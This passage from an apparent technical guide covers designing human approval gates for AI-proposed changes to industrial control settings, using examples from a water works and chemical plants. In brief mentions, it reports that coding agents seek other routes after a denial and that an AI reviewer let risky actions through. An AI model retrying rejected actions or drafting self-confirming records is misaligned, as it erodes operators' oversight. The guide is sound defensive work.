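Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the AI agents improved. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers have less to comment on when they find nothing wrong. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because queues were longer rather than because reviewers read more closely.

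Some users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had allowed every command that begins with "python" to run without approval, which covers almost anything a program can do.

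*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such shortcuts to damage. It examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, typically by showing a command without its effect on the files. A prompt that read only "write 0.5 to LAL-204" would similarly fail to explain how the change would affect the tank's low-level alarm.

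A plant shouldn't stop asking for approval just because its staff have approved many changes in a row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Software that learned from approvals given out of fatigue would treat them as the approvers' preferences.

### A time budget for one shift

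Managers can estimate in advance whether approvers will have time to review proposals properly. Suppose an operator at the water works has a twelve-hour shift, or 720 minutes, of which alarms, inspections, work permits and handover take 600. The rest is available for approvals:

proposals per shift = minutes available / minutes per review

If a proper review takes five minutes, including checking the second sensor and the preview, the operator can handle 24 proposals in two hours. If it also takes a minute to get back to the interrupted task after each review, the number falls to 20. If the gate sends 60 proposals in that time, the operator has two minutes for each, and only one of those is left for the review itself.

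Requiring operators to give a reason, at 30 seconds per proposal, would add 30 minutes for 60 proposals, a quarter of the time available. An operator short of time would probably make up those minutes by checking less. Slower confirmation therefore makes sense only for changes that justify the time.

Combining steps that belong together can reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that ask for one decision on a plan instead of a decision at every step. The water works could present "3.4 metres at 22:00, back to 3.0 at 06:00" as a single proposal. The approver would review the whole night at once, and nobody could forget to approve the return to 3.0.

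Another option is to let software review routine changes. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions by a coding agent, of which 720 went beyond its fixed boundaries and would have required a person's approval. A separate AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those 7 and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. The reviewer therefore reduced interruptions from 720 to 3, but it missed about 10% of the overreaching actions in a set of artificial test cases.

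Filters also change the proportion of wrong proposals among those a person sees. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 proposals were wrong. Suppose software approves 800 small, reversible changes, 2 of which are wrong. The approver then sees 200 proposals, of which 18 (9%) are wrong, and has more reason to stay alert. If the software instead stops 16 wrong proposals and sends the rest to the approver, only 4 of 984 (0.4%) are wrong. The second filter lets fewer wrong changes through unseen, but it makes wrong proposals rarer for the approver, and people tend to miss rare targets.

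During a fault, the time before a trip matters more than the total for the shift. The leaking reflux drum in OperAItor stops the plant 36 minutes after the leak begins. Suppose detection and diagnosis take 5 minutes, the AI system and its preview take 2, and the plant needs 10 to respond to the change. That leaves 19 minutes for approval. A five-minute review fits easily if the operator is free, but if three routine proposals are ahead of it and each also takes five minutes, the decision comes after 20 minutes, which is too late.

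The gate should therefore order its queue by deadline and hold back routine proposals during an upset. Each request should show the latest time approval would still help. These measures aren't enough for the failed pump described earlier, but its standby could start automatically, without waiting for approval.

### One approval for one change

An approval should cover the exact change that the approver reviewed, expire after a set time and work only once. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses European payment rules as a model. When a customer authorises a remote payment, the rules tie the authentication code to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

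For the overnight filling of the water works' tank, an approval given at 21:55 might contain the following:

| Part of the approval | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | LIC-204 setpoint, 3.0 → 3.4 m |
| Time of writing | 22:00 |
| Expiry | 22:19 |
| Conditions at writing | Setpoint still 3.0 m, level between 2.9 and 3.1 m, loop in automatic, both level sensors agree |
| Uses | One |

The expiry time should depend on how quickly the plant can move away from the state that the approver saw:

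lifetime = change in state that the review can tolerate / fastest likely rate of change

If the review remains valid while the level is within 0.1 metres of its value at approval, and the level can change by 0.25 metres an hour, the approval lasts 24 minutes. The reflux drum in the earlier diff was losing 28 kilomoles an hour, so with a tolerance of one kilomole, an approval there would last about two minutes. A standard one-hour lifetime would be too long in both cases.

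A pump may fail ten seconds after the approval, before the time limit expires, so the software should recheck the conditions immediately before it writes. The controller should read the old setpoint and write the new one in a single operation, so that nobody can change the setpoint in between. If a colleague has lowered it to 2.8 metres since the approval, the software does not write 3.4.

When a condition fails, the software should cancel the approval and tell the approver. It shouldn't keep the approval pending until the condition is met again. If the level left the permitted band at 21:59 and came back at 03:00, the software would then change the setpoint five hours late, when the operator had forgotten about it or gone home.

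Broad approvals undermine these limits. Some coding tools let a user approve an action once or for the rest of the session. The second option would be convenient during a busy control-room shift, but an operator who selects "allow setpoint changes on this tank today" is no longer approving each change, and only the software's limits constrain them. Software can also apply a past approval too broadly, for example by treating an operator's acceptance of 3.4 metres as authorisation for 3.5 metres ten minutes later. Anthropic found that its automatic reviewer sometimes identified an action as dangerous but let it through because the user had approved something similar earlier.

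### Silence, rejection and the way back

An unanswered proposal should leave the plant's settings unchanged, but it should still be followed up. If the proposal responds to a fault, the gate can alert the shift supervisor. A routine proposal can expire, and the AI system can submit a new one with fresh readings.

Rejecting a change should take no more effort than approving it. The two buttons should be equally easy to reach, and neither should respond to a stray press of Enter. If the software must have a default, "no change" would fit the principle in NRC's guidelines on data protection that a default should not add to the risk of loss. If the plant asks operators for a reason, it should ask whether they approve or reject the change.

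Rejecting a proposal can still become more work if the AI system keeps trying. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, coding agents look for another route after a user denies permission. Suppose an approver rejects a wrong proposal 60% of the time and the AI system submits four slightly different versions. If the decisions are independent, the approver rejects all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The actual figure should be higher, because approvers would remember earlier versions, at least until a new shift took over.

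The gate can limit this by showing earlier rejections beside the new version and holding further proposals for the same loop until new evidence arrives. Claude Code's automatic mode has a comparable limit. According to Anthropic, it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The approver should be able to request a corrected proposal, since too strict a limit would delay it.

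The gate also needs to store a way to reverse every approved change. NRC's guidelines say that users should be able to reverse any action immediately with an undo command. Undo is straightforward for a stored file but harder for a plant, because restoring a setting doesn't restore the plant's state. Reversing a change can also cause an upset. For example, raising the reflux drum's level setpoint from 20 back to 30 kilomoles in one step could shut off the product flow, so the stored reversal may need to raise it gradually.

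Sometimes a change can be undone only for a limited time. In the earlier preview, the water works lowered its setpoint from 3.0 to 2.0 metres at 17:00. By 18:00, with the inlet shut, the level would be 2.25 metres. If the operator restored the old setpoint then, the inlet would open fully, but the level would still fall by 0.25 metres an hour and reach the 1.5-metre alarm at 21:00. After 18:20, restoring the setpoint would have no effect that evening because the inlet would already be fully open.

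*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. For this proposal, the prompt could read "reversible without a low-level alarm until 18:00", and the software could remind the operator at 17:45 to check the level against the preview.

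## Two-person sign-off

For serious changes, a plant can require dual approval, in which two people must accept a proposal before the software applies it. The second person adds protection only by catching wrong proposals that the first one misses, so the benefit depends on how often the two make the same mistake.

### Dual approval and similar arrangements

Suppose the AI system at the water works proposes lowering the tank's low-level alarm from 1.5 metres to 0.5 metres. A second person could check the proposal in several ways, and plants may call all of them "double-checking".

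| Arrangement | What the second person does | Can the first person release the change alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Dual approval | Makes a separate decision to accept or reject the proposal | No |
| Second signature on the same screen | Sees the first person's acceptance and adds a signature below it | No |
| Independent recalculation | Works out from pump and demand data how long operators would have to respond | Yes, unless the plant gives the second person a veto |
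| Supervision | Oversees the operator's work and may step in | Yes |

Two-person sign-off is strongest when one of the people who must accept the proposal also recalculates the response time. Having two people sign the same screen meets the formal condition for dual approval, since neither can act alone, but the second signature may add no new information. A recalculation does add information, but the person who does it may not have the authority to stop the change unless their approval is also required.

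Plant software already supports paired signatures. GE's CIMPLICITY, for example, can require one electronic signature from the person changing a setpoint and another from someone with permission to verify the change. Plant staff still have to decide what the verifier should check.

### What the security standards require

IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 3-3, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), covers whole systems, and ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018) covers their components. In both, the rules on user permissions include dual approval. Part 4-2 requires components to support it "when action can result in serious impact on the industrial process", such as a setpoint change in a critical process. It advises against dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response,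 such as an emergency shutdown.

Both parts require two-person sign-off only at security level 4, the highest, which is for protection against skilled, well-resourced and highly motivated attackers. A plant that aims for level 3 can comply without it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two similar controls in SP 800-53, its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires two authorised people to approve whichever commands the organisation selects. It is meant to reduce insider threats, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* applies to system changes and calls for two people who can tell whether these are "correct implementations of approved changes". At the water works, they would confirm that the software was about to write the approved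 0.5 metres, but wouldn't have to consider whether 0.5 metres leaves operators enough time.

These requirements mainly guard against people who issue commands without authorisation or by mistake. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives the usual security argument that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone. An attacker with one stolen password couldn't lower the alarm limit. But a wrong AI proposal arrives through an authorised channel, and two honest people can both accept it.

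The gate should count only people as approvers, and it should refuse two acceptances from the same person. *Embedded Device Security Assurance* (2010), a certification specification from the ISA Security Compliance Institute, describes dual approval as cooperation between two people "(or possibly processes or devices)". A plant could read this as allowing the AI system's proposal to count as one approval and the operator's acceptance as the other.

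### How often both approvers miss

The share of wrong proposals that gets past two approvers is:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each approver misses 30% of wrong proposals. If their misses are independent, 9% of wrong proposals get past both (0.30 × 0.30). If the second approver misses 80% of the wrong proposals that the first missed, 24% get past both (0.30 × 0.80). The table applies these rates to 20 wrong proposals.

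| Approvers | Share missed | Wrong proposals accepted | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 6 | 3.3 |
| Two, with independent misses | 9% | 1.8 | 11 |
| Two, with overlapping misses | 24% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Only the independent pair reaches the factor of 10 that Britain's safety regulator sets as the maximum for a low-integrity alarm. A plant can't tell from the approvers' individual records which kind of pair it has, because the second approver in an overlapping pair can still miss 30% of wrong proposals overall while missing only about 9% of those the first one catches. To tell the difference, managers would need to know how often both approvers miss the same proposal.

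A second approver also rejects some right proposals. Suppose there are 980 right proposals, each approver rejects 5% of them, and either can block a change. If these false rejections are independent, the second approver raises their number from 49 to about 96. When the approvers' misses overlap, the second catches only 1.2 more wrong proposals while adding those 47 false rejections. The pair is then slightly worse than one approver at separating wrong proposals from right ones, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 compared with 2.2.

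### Why approvers miss the same proposals

Two approvers sometimes miss the same error because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half the wrong proposals are easy, and each approver misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each misses 55%. Each approver still misses 30% overall. Even if they never speak to each other, both miss about 15%, because both often miss the hard ones.

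A shared display makes two approvers more likely to miss the same error. If the tank's level sensor has stuck at 2.5 metres, both see 2.5. If they both read "second sensor agrees" in a shared AI summary, they may both decide not to look at the second sensor. In the acetone-plant experiments, the second model, used as a judge, could likewise repeat the proposing model's mistakes.

Approvers may review a change less carefully when they know someone else must also sign. Each may rely on the other to check the sensor. Rank can make this worse, because a new operator may hesitate to reject a change that the chief engineer has already accepted. Advisers in Polish job centres similarly hesitated to override an algorithm when their managers disapproved. The chief engineer may also sign quickly because the operator knows the tank better.

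### Automation bias in two-person crews

The most direct experiment on whether a second person helps used simulated flying. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and the rest in 48 pairs. The students kept an aircraft symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press.

The aid gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. The researchers had told everyone that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Participants still followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews did not do measurably better than people working alone, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), also reports that teams and solo performers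 were equally likely to follow wrong instructions.

The experiment was large enough to rule out the full benefit of having two people check independently. If a person working alone follows about 3.25 of six wrong instructions (54%), two independent people would both follow about 1.8 of them (29%). A study of this size would almost certainly have detected such a drop, but it could have missed an improvement of half an error, so the second person may have helped a little.

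The crews weren't using dual approval, however, because only the pilot pressed the buttons and the aid's instruction could take effect without the co-pilot's agreement. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems while monitoring the instruments. A second approver at a plant would have a veto and could give the proposal their full attention, though they might also be answering alarms.

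The same experiment tested reminders and training. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Students whose training only mentioned that they could check the aid followed 3.84 wrong instructions on average, and those whose training required them to check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced the average to 2.59. Even this group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, so training can support a second review but can't replace a better design.

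### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before one of them gives the dose. This check resembles dual approval more closely than a flight crew does, because the second nurse reviews a specific action before it happens.

Evidence that these checks prevent errors is limited, but that doesn't show that they don't work. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that error rates are lower with double-checking than with single-checking. Most of the comparisons in that review didn't establish whether the nurses had checked independently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* (2025) cites a review by Koyama and colleagues and describes double-checking as ineffective in the way nurses carry it out. It gives poor reporting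 of adherence and the lack of a clear definition as possible reasons.

Some of the data on two-person checking is too sparse to show whether the second person reduces errors. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months of single-checking, against five in the same months of the previous year. If the number of doses was similar in both periods, these counts are compatible with a rate of reported errors under single-checking anywhere from about a sixth to nearly four times the rate under double-checking. The counts also leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

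Other results favour double-checking. In the intensive-care study, 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions had omitted doses, and the article reports a 30% lower risk of omission with double-checking. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists* surveyed staff at eight Ethiopian teaching hospitals and reports about 3.5 times the risk of error among those who didn't always double-check their drugs. It also cites a US randomised trial in which double-checked doses had fewer errors. But the survey's "double-check" may mean one anaesthetist checking twice, and people who check consistently may be more careful in other ways.

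A record of a double check shows little about how the two people carried it out. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a systematic review, describes practice ranging from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded workspaces and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. An operator who tells a colleague "the level's fine, I've approved it, can you sign?" is asking for a primed check, and the gate's log would still show two names.

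The comparison with medicine may make dual approval look more effective than it is for control settings. A nurse can often check the dose in the syringe against a written prescription. Approvers at the water works usually have no such reference for the tank's setpoint, so they have to judge whether the proposal itself is right.

### Designs that restore independence

A plant can reduce the overlap by giving the second approver different evidence. For a proposal to fill the tank, one person could review the AI system's record while the other reads the gauge at the tank and checks the inflow and outflow. The second person might then discover that the level sensor has stuck, which neither could do if both were sent the same screenshot.

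Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that presenting the plant's own readings clearly can help. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem that each stated how reliable the computer and gauges were. Overall they showed no preference for the computer, and they generally followed the more reliable source. Skitka interpreted this to mean that people in the flying experiments followed wrong instructions mainly because they didn't check the gauges, not because they saw the readings and discounted them. But reading about a conflict is much easier than finding one during a busy shift.

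The second approver can also predict the outcome before seeing the first approver's decision or the AI system's forecast. For the earlier proposal to lower the tank's setpoint from 3.0 to 2.0 metres at 17:00, the gate could show an engineer the tank's area, the expected demand and the inlet's capacity, then ask for the lowest level that evening. The correct answer is about 1.33 metres, as in the earlier preview. If the AI system forecast that the level would settle at 2.0 metres, the software can hold the proposal and show both approvers the difference.

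Hiding the first person's decision is easy, since the software only has to keep it off the second person's screen until both have answered. The software can't stop them from talking across the control room, so the plant also needs a rule that they discuss the proposal only after both have answered. The discussion is still useful, because either may know something the other doesn't.

A more thorough design gives the two people different questions. For a change to the outlet pump's program, the operator would check the plant's current state, including whether the level reading is right and whether anyone is working on the pump. The engineer would check the logic, including whether the new program lets the pump run with the tank nearly empty.

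Two specialists can each miss more errors than a generalist but miss fewer as a pair. Suppose half of the wrong proposals contain errors about the plant's state and the other half contain errors in the logic. The operator misses 10% of the state errors and 80% of the logic errors, while the engineer misses 80% of the state errors and 10% of the logic errors. Each misses 45% overall, more than the 30% in the earlier example. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, both miss 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, slightly fewer than the pair of independent generalists.

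This calculation assumes each specialist is very good at their own question. If the engineer is on leave and a second operator signs instead, nobody qualified to judge the logic has reviewed it. The gate should therefore require one person from each role rather than any two authorised people. It should also assign someone to check for problems that neither question covers, such as harm to a neighbouring unit.

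### Diluted responsibility and delay

A common objection to dual approval is that two people who share responsibility may each do less, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People can also hand responsibility to a machine. In another of Skitka's flying experiments, students who felt that the automated aid let them hand off responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

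Telling both approvers that they are responsible may not solve the problem, since the crews in Skitka's experiment had received that instruction. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots flying with automated cockpits. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. The pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful people.

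When two people approve the same change, each may assume that the other has checked it. Giving them separate questions prevents this. For example, the operator alone confirms the tank's level, and the engineer alone confirms the pump logic. The log should record each person's question, answer and evidence, because two signatures under "approved" don't show who checked the sensor.

Delay is a more serious objection during a fault. In the earlier example of the leaking reflux drum, there were 19 minutes to approve the change. If an operator reviews the proposal for five minutes, takes ten minutes to reach an engineer and then waits five minutes for the engineer's review, the decision comes after 20 minutes. Alerting both people at once reduces this to 15 minutes, and neither begins their review knowing the other's decision.

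Simultaneous review is too slow for some faults, and the standards allow for this. According to Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, an earlier version of NIST's control did not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depended on an immediate response. The current version instead calls for organisations to consider the risk of using dual authorisation in such cases. ISA's standard also requires components at security levels 3 and 4 to support a supervisor's manual override for a set time or sequence of events.

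The plant can also require two people to accept a serious change but let either of them reject it, and let one person start an agreed emergency action. One person can then still stop something dangerous, but this doesn't help when the urgent action is itself an unfamiliar AI proposal. For those cases, the plant has to decide in advance whether one qualified person may approve alone.

Two-person sign-off suits changes that are serious but not urgent, such as a new alarm limit or an edit to the outlet pump's program. If the water works has only one operator at night, such a proposal can stay in the queue until an engineer arrives in the morning. The old alarm limit remains in force until then, so the delay does little harm.

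## Linking approval to management-of-change records

An approval gate's log records who accepted a change and when, but not the reason for the change or the hazards considered. Plants keep that information in management-of-change (MOC) records, which they create as they formally review, authorise and document a change before making it. If the gate can read these records, it can compare an AI system's proposal with the changes that people have already reviewed.

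### What the US rule requires

In the United States, the safety rule 29 CFR 1910.119 requires an MOC procedure for processes that hold listed dangerous chemicals above set quantities and, with some exceptions, for processes with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid in one place (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, text as of August 2026). The rule doesn't cover a drinking-water tank, but the water works could follow the same steps voluntarily.

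Paragraph (l) of the rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as a new level sensor of the same model. Before any other change, the employer's procedure must address five matters. The table applies them to the AI system's proposal to lower the tank's low-level alarm from 1.5 metres to 0.5.

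| What the procedure must address | Question about the alarm |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why would 0.5 metres be better than 1.5? |
| Effect on safety and health | Is 48 minutes enough time to respond, instead of 4.8 hours? |
| Changes to operating procedures | Which instructions assume that the alarm sounds at 1.5 metres? |
| Time period | Is the change permanent or only for some maintenance work? |
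| Authorisation | Who has to approve it? |

Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must also inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The employer must update any safety information or operating procedures that the change makes out of date. A larger modification needs a safety review before start-up to confirm, among other things, that the procedures are adequate and the training is complete.

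If the alarm change takes effect as soon as an operator accepts it, the operator has no time to train the other shifts first. The review therefore has to finish before the proposal reaches the gate, or the gate has to hold the proposal until the review is done.

The length of the review depends on the change. Guidance in an appendix to the rule suggests that a checklist reviewed by one authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

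### Where operation ends and change begins

The same guidance says that operators need the freedom to run the process within its established limits for pressure, temperature, flow and so on. Running it outside those limits requires review and approval under the MOC procedure. Revisions to computer programs count as changes, as do changes to alarms and interlocks (an interlock is logic that blocks an action until certain conditions hold). At the water works, the line would usually fall as follows:

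| Proposal | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Tank setpoint from 3.0 to 3.4 m, in an approved range of 2.0 to 3.5 m | Operation |
| Tank setpoint from 3.0 to 3.7 m | Change |
| Low-level alarm from 1.5 to 0.5 m | Change |
| Safety shut-off from 3.9 to 4.1 m | Change, under the safety system's own procedures |
| New logic that lets the outlet pump run with the tank nearly empty | Change |

For alarms, plants can also use ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation (ISA). According to ISA, the standard gives some requirements and recommendations for a management-of-change procedure but doesn't set out a specific one. It covers the alarms that safety systems raise, but the design of those systems falls under a separate standard.

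ISA-18.2 sets out a life cycle for alarms, and ISA lists management of change among the steps, along with identification, rationalisation, design, operation and audit. ISA (2016) describes identification as finding a possible need for a new alarm or a change to an existing one. An AI system's proposal to move an alarm limit belongs at this step. The plant still has to justify the new limit in rationalisation, so the proposal shouldn't go straight from the AI system to the approver.

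Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a white paper from a maker of control systems, attributes alarm settings that change from one operator to the next to a lack of management-of-change procedures. An AI system that adjusted alarm limits to suit each shift could cause the same problem.

The gate software should decide whether a proposal is normal operation or a change that needs management-of-change review, using a list of settings and approved ranges that engineers maintain. If the AI system labelled its own proposals, a single wrong label could let a change to an alarm setting skip that review.

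A list won't settle every case, because the guidance also counts "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" as changes. An AI optimiser may move setpoints for that purpose while staying inside the approved range. A reasonable reading is that the approved range covers routine adjustments, but a lasting move to a new operating point needs a record. The plant then has to decide when a series of adjustments has become a lasting move.

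### Drift, retuning and temporary changes

Suppose the AI system lowers the tank's setpoint by 0.1 metres a week for eight weeks, from 3.0 metres to 2.2. Every value is in the approved range, and the total change reaches but does not exceed the cumulative limit of 0.8 metres used earlier, so nothing triggers the MOC procedure.

The hazard review may have relied on the old level, however. Suppose it assumed that, if the supply main burst, staff would have three hours to open a standby supply before the outlet pump stopped at 0.3 metres. The tank covers 400 square metres and the town draws 300 cubic metres an hour, so the lowest starting level that gives them three hours is:

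0.3 + (3 × 300 / 400) = 2.55 metres

The fifth cut takes the setpoint below that level. By the eighth, staff would have about two and a half hours. The gate could therefore require a change record for any setpoint below 2.55 metres, even though the approved range extends down to 2.0. This works only if the hazard review states its assumptions as numbers that software can use.

Retuning is harder to classify, and the US rule doesn't mention tuning values. A new Kp changes how the loop will respond to the next upset, but it leaves the setpoint, alarms and limits where they were, and a full review of every retuned loop would discourage useful maintenance. One compromise is to review a range of values once. If engineers have shown that the tank's loop is stable with a Kp between 15 and 25, a value in that range could count as operation. A value outside it, or any retuning of a loop that the hazard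 review relies on, would need a record.

Temporary changes must also go through the MOC procedure. According to the guidance in eCFR, they have caused a number of catastrophes, and they tend to become permanent without a monitored time limit. A gate can store the end date and the old value, then alert the operator when that date arrives. It shouldn't always restore the old value automatically, because restoring pump logic could start a pump that somebody is repairing. Extensions also need a limit, since three two-week extensions turn a two-week change into an eight-week one. The plant could require the full review for a permanent change before it grants a second extension.

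During a fault, there may be no time for an MOC review. With the leaking reflux drum, reducing the feed and raising the temperature setpoint kept the plant running. These adjustments would count as operation, without needing an MOC review, if both values were within approved limits. The rule also requires written procedures for emergency operations, so a plant can review likely emergency actions in advance.

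### What a linked gate can show the approver

Suppose the water works has authorised a lower alarm limit while contractors clean the tank, and the AI system then proposes a different one. The gate could show the two side by side:

| | Authorised change | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Low-level alarm, east tank | Low-level alarm, east tank |
| New value | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Duration | 2 to 15 March | From 14 March, no end date |
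| Reason | Tank partly drained for cleaning | Fewer unnecessary alarms |
| Time from alarm to pump stop | 2.8 hours | 48 minutes |
| Staff informed | Two shifts of four | None |

Software can detect that the value and the duration both fall outside the authorised change. A change diff would show the alarm limit moving from its current value to 0.5 metres, but not that reviewers had settled on 1.0 metres. The approver can also see from the record why the difference matters, because the reviewers accepted a response time of 2.8 hours and nobody has considered 48 minutes.

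The gate can also list other open changes on the same equipment. Suppose one of them raises the outlet pump's stop level from 0.3 metres to 0.6. With the alarm at 0.5 metres, the pump would then stop before the alarm sounded. Even an alarm at the authorised limit of 1.0 metre would sound only 1.6 hours before the pump stopped. Each change looked acceptable to its reviewers, and the problem appears only when someone compares the two.

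Change records can show that the AI system is out of date. CISA and its partner agencies warn that changes to a production process can affect an AI model's performance. If contractors fitted a smaller inlet valve last week, the gate could warn the approver that the simulation preview is still based on the old one.

A missing record is much more informative than a matching one. Suppose 95% of correct proposals match an authorised change, and 60% of wrong ones do too, because a wrong value can still lie within an authorised range. If 2% of all proposals are wrong, then 14% of those without a match are wrong, compared with 1.3% of those with one. A green tick beside "authorised change found" should therefore do little to reassure the approver.

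Maintaining the link takes work because someone has to enter each setting, range and end date in a form that software can read. Older records may contain only a note such as "see attached drawing". If a proposal doesn't match the record, the software should send it to an engineer rather than reject it automatically, because incomplete records would otherwise block correct proposals.

### The explosion at Bayer CropScience

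On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, and killed two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) reports that staff were restarting a production unit after replacing the vessel and installing a new control system.

The vessel broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. This reaction gives off heat, so the operators were supposed to put in clean solvent and heat it to 135 °C before adding any methomyl. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough and the liquid was circulating. During this restart, operators bypassed the temperature interlock, programmers left the circulation interlock bypassed, and nobody put in the solvent first. Problems upstream had also made the methomyl far more concentrated than usual,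 and the reaction ran out of control.

Bypassing the temperature interlock had become a habit. Operators told investigators that the heater reached only about 130 °C, so some of them bypassed the interlock at start-up and let the reaction supply the last few degrees. They repeated this temporary change at each start-up without the safety review that Bayer's management-of-change programme required. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had recommended revising the procedures for temporary bypasses.

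Bayer used its MOC programme to replace the vessel, and the board found that the new vessel played no part in the accident. The MOC process for the control system didn't include a hazard analysis of whether people could bypass the interlocks. Training was also inadequate. Managers assumed that operators had learned the new system on a neighbouring unit, but some displays now used different units of measurement, and operators attached paper conversion sheets to the console.

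The board's formal list of causes covers the start-up review, training and equipment checks, but not management of change. The board's summary does include "unevaluated temporary changes" among the contributing factors.

No AI system was involved, so a gate for AI proposals alone would have made no difference. A broader gate that required a matching management-of-change record for every change to the control system, including bypasses, might have helped, because the operators would have had none for bypassing the temperature interlock. An approver could also have seen that the 2005 hazard analysis relied on that interlock to prevent a runaway reaction.

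Such a gate could also have caught an undocumented change to the heating and cooling logic, though correcting the logic would not have prevented the accident. The new logic closed two valves at once and stopped the circulation about 12 minutes before the explosion, but the board and Bayer both concluded that the cooler could not have stopped the reaction even with full circulation.

Supervisors at the plant commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems, and the same habit would have let operators get past an approval gate. It is also unclear whether managers would have refused the bypass. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report says they were unaware of the practice, but an investigator quoted in the board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) says they knew about it.

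Some of the records were wrong as well. On the start-up checklist, someone had answered "yes" to whether the operating procedures adequately covered the change, although nobody had revised them for the new control system. The 2005 hazard analysis listed "no consequence" for a high concentration of residue upstream. A linked gate would have shown an approver both entries as evidence that the plant was ready.

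Other failures were unrelated to control settings. Staff didn't review laboratory results that showed too much methomyl, and the night shift didn't tell the day shift that it had started filling the vessel. The board thought proper handovers would most likely have prevented the accident.

### Change records drafted by the AI system

If the AI system wrote the change record for its own proposal, the record would match the proposal whether the proposal was right or wrong, so the approver could not use the match to judge the proposal. A plant may be tempted to allow this because language models can fill in change forms quickly.

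Suppose the AI system reads winter demand figures in July and concludes that the alarm limit can safely drop to 0.5 metres. It would probably use the same figures to fill in the technical basis, the response time and the effect on safety. An approver might take these three consistent entries as three pieces of evidence, although all three came from one mistake. CISA and its partners warn that AI can also fabricate plausible but false information.

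AI drafting is still useful because people can overlook documents that a change affects. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported that the operating procedure for Bayer's methomyl unit was more than 1,000 pages long. An AI system could search such a document for every instruction that mentions the old alarm limit. An engineer could check each result against the text, and software could hold the change until someone had revised those pages.

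The AI system could also fill in the tag, the old and new values and the list of affected equipment, since software can check these against the controller. A person should work out the technical basis and the effect on safety from the plant's data before reading the AI system's version. The record should show who or what wrote each entry. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system under a separate identity from users and other machines, which would make this possible.

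### Sending AI recommendations through existing procedures

CISA and its partners advise putting AI recommendations through existing change management. This suits alarm limits, control logic and larger retunings, because the plant already has reviewers, forms and training arrangements for them. It helps little with setpoint changes inside the approved range. A plant that treats these as normal operation has no change process for them, so the approval gate is the only check on them.

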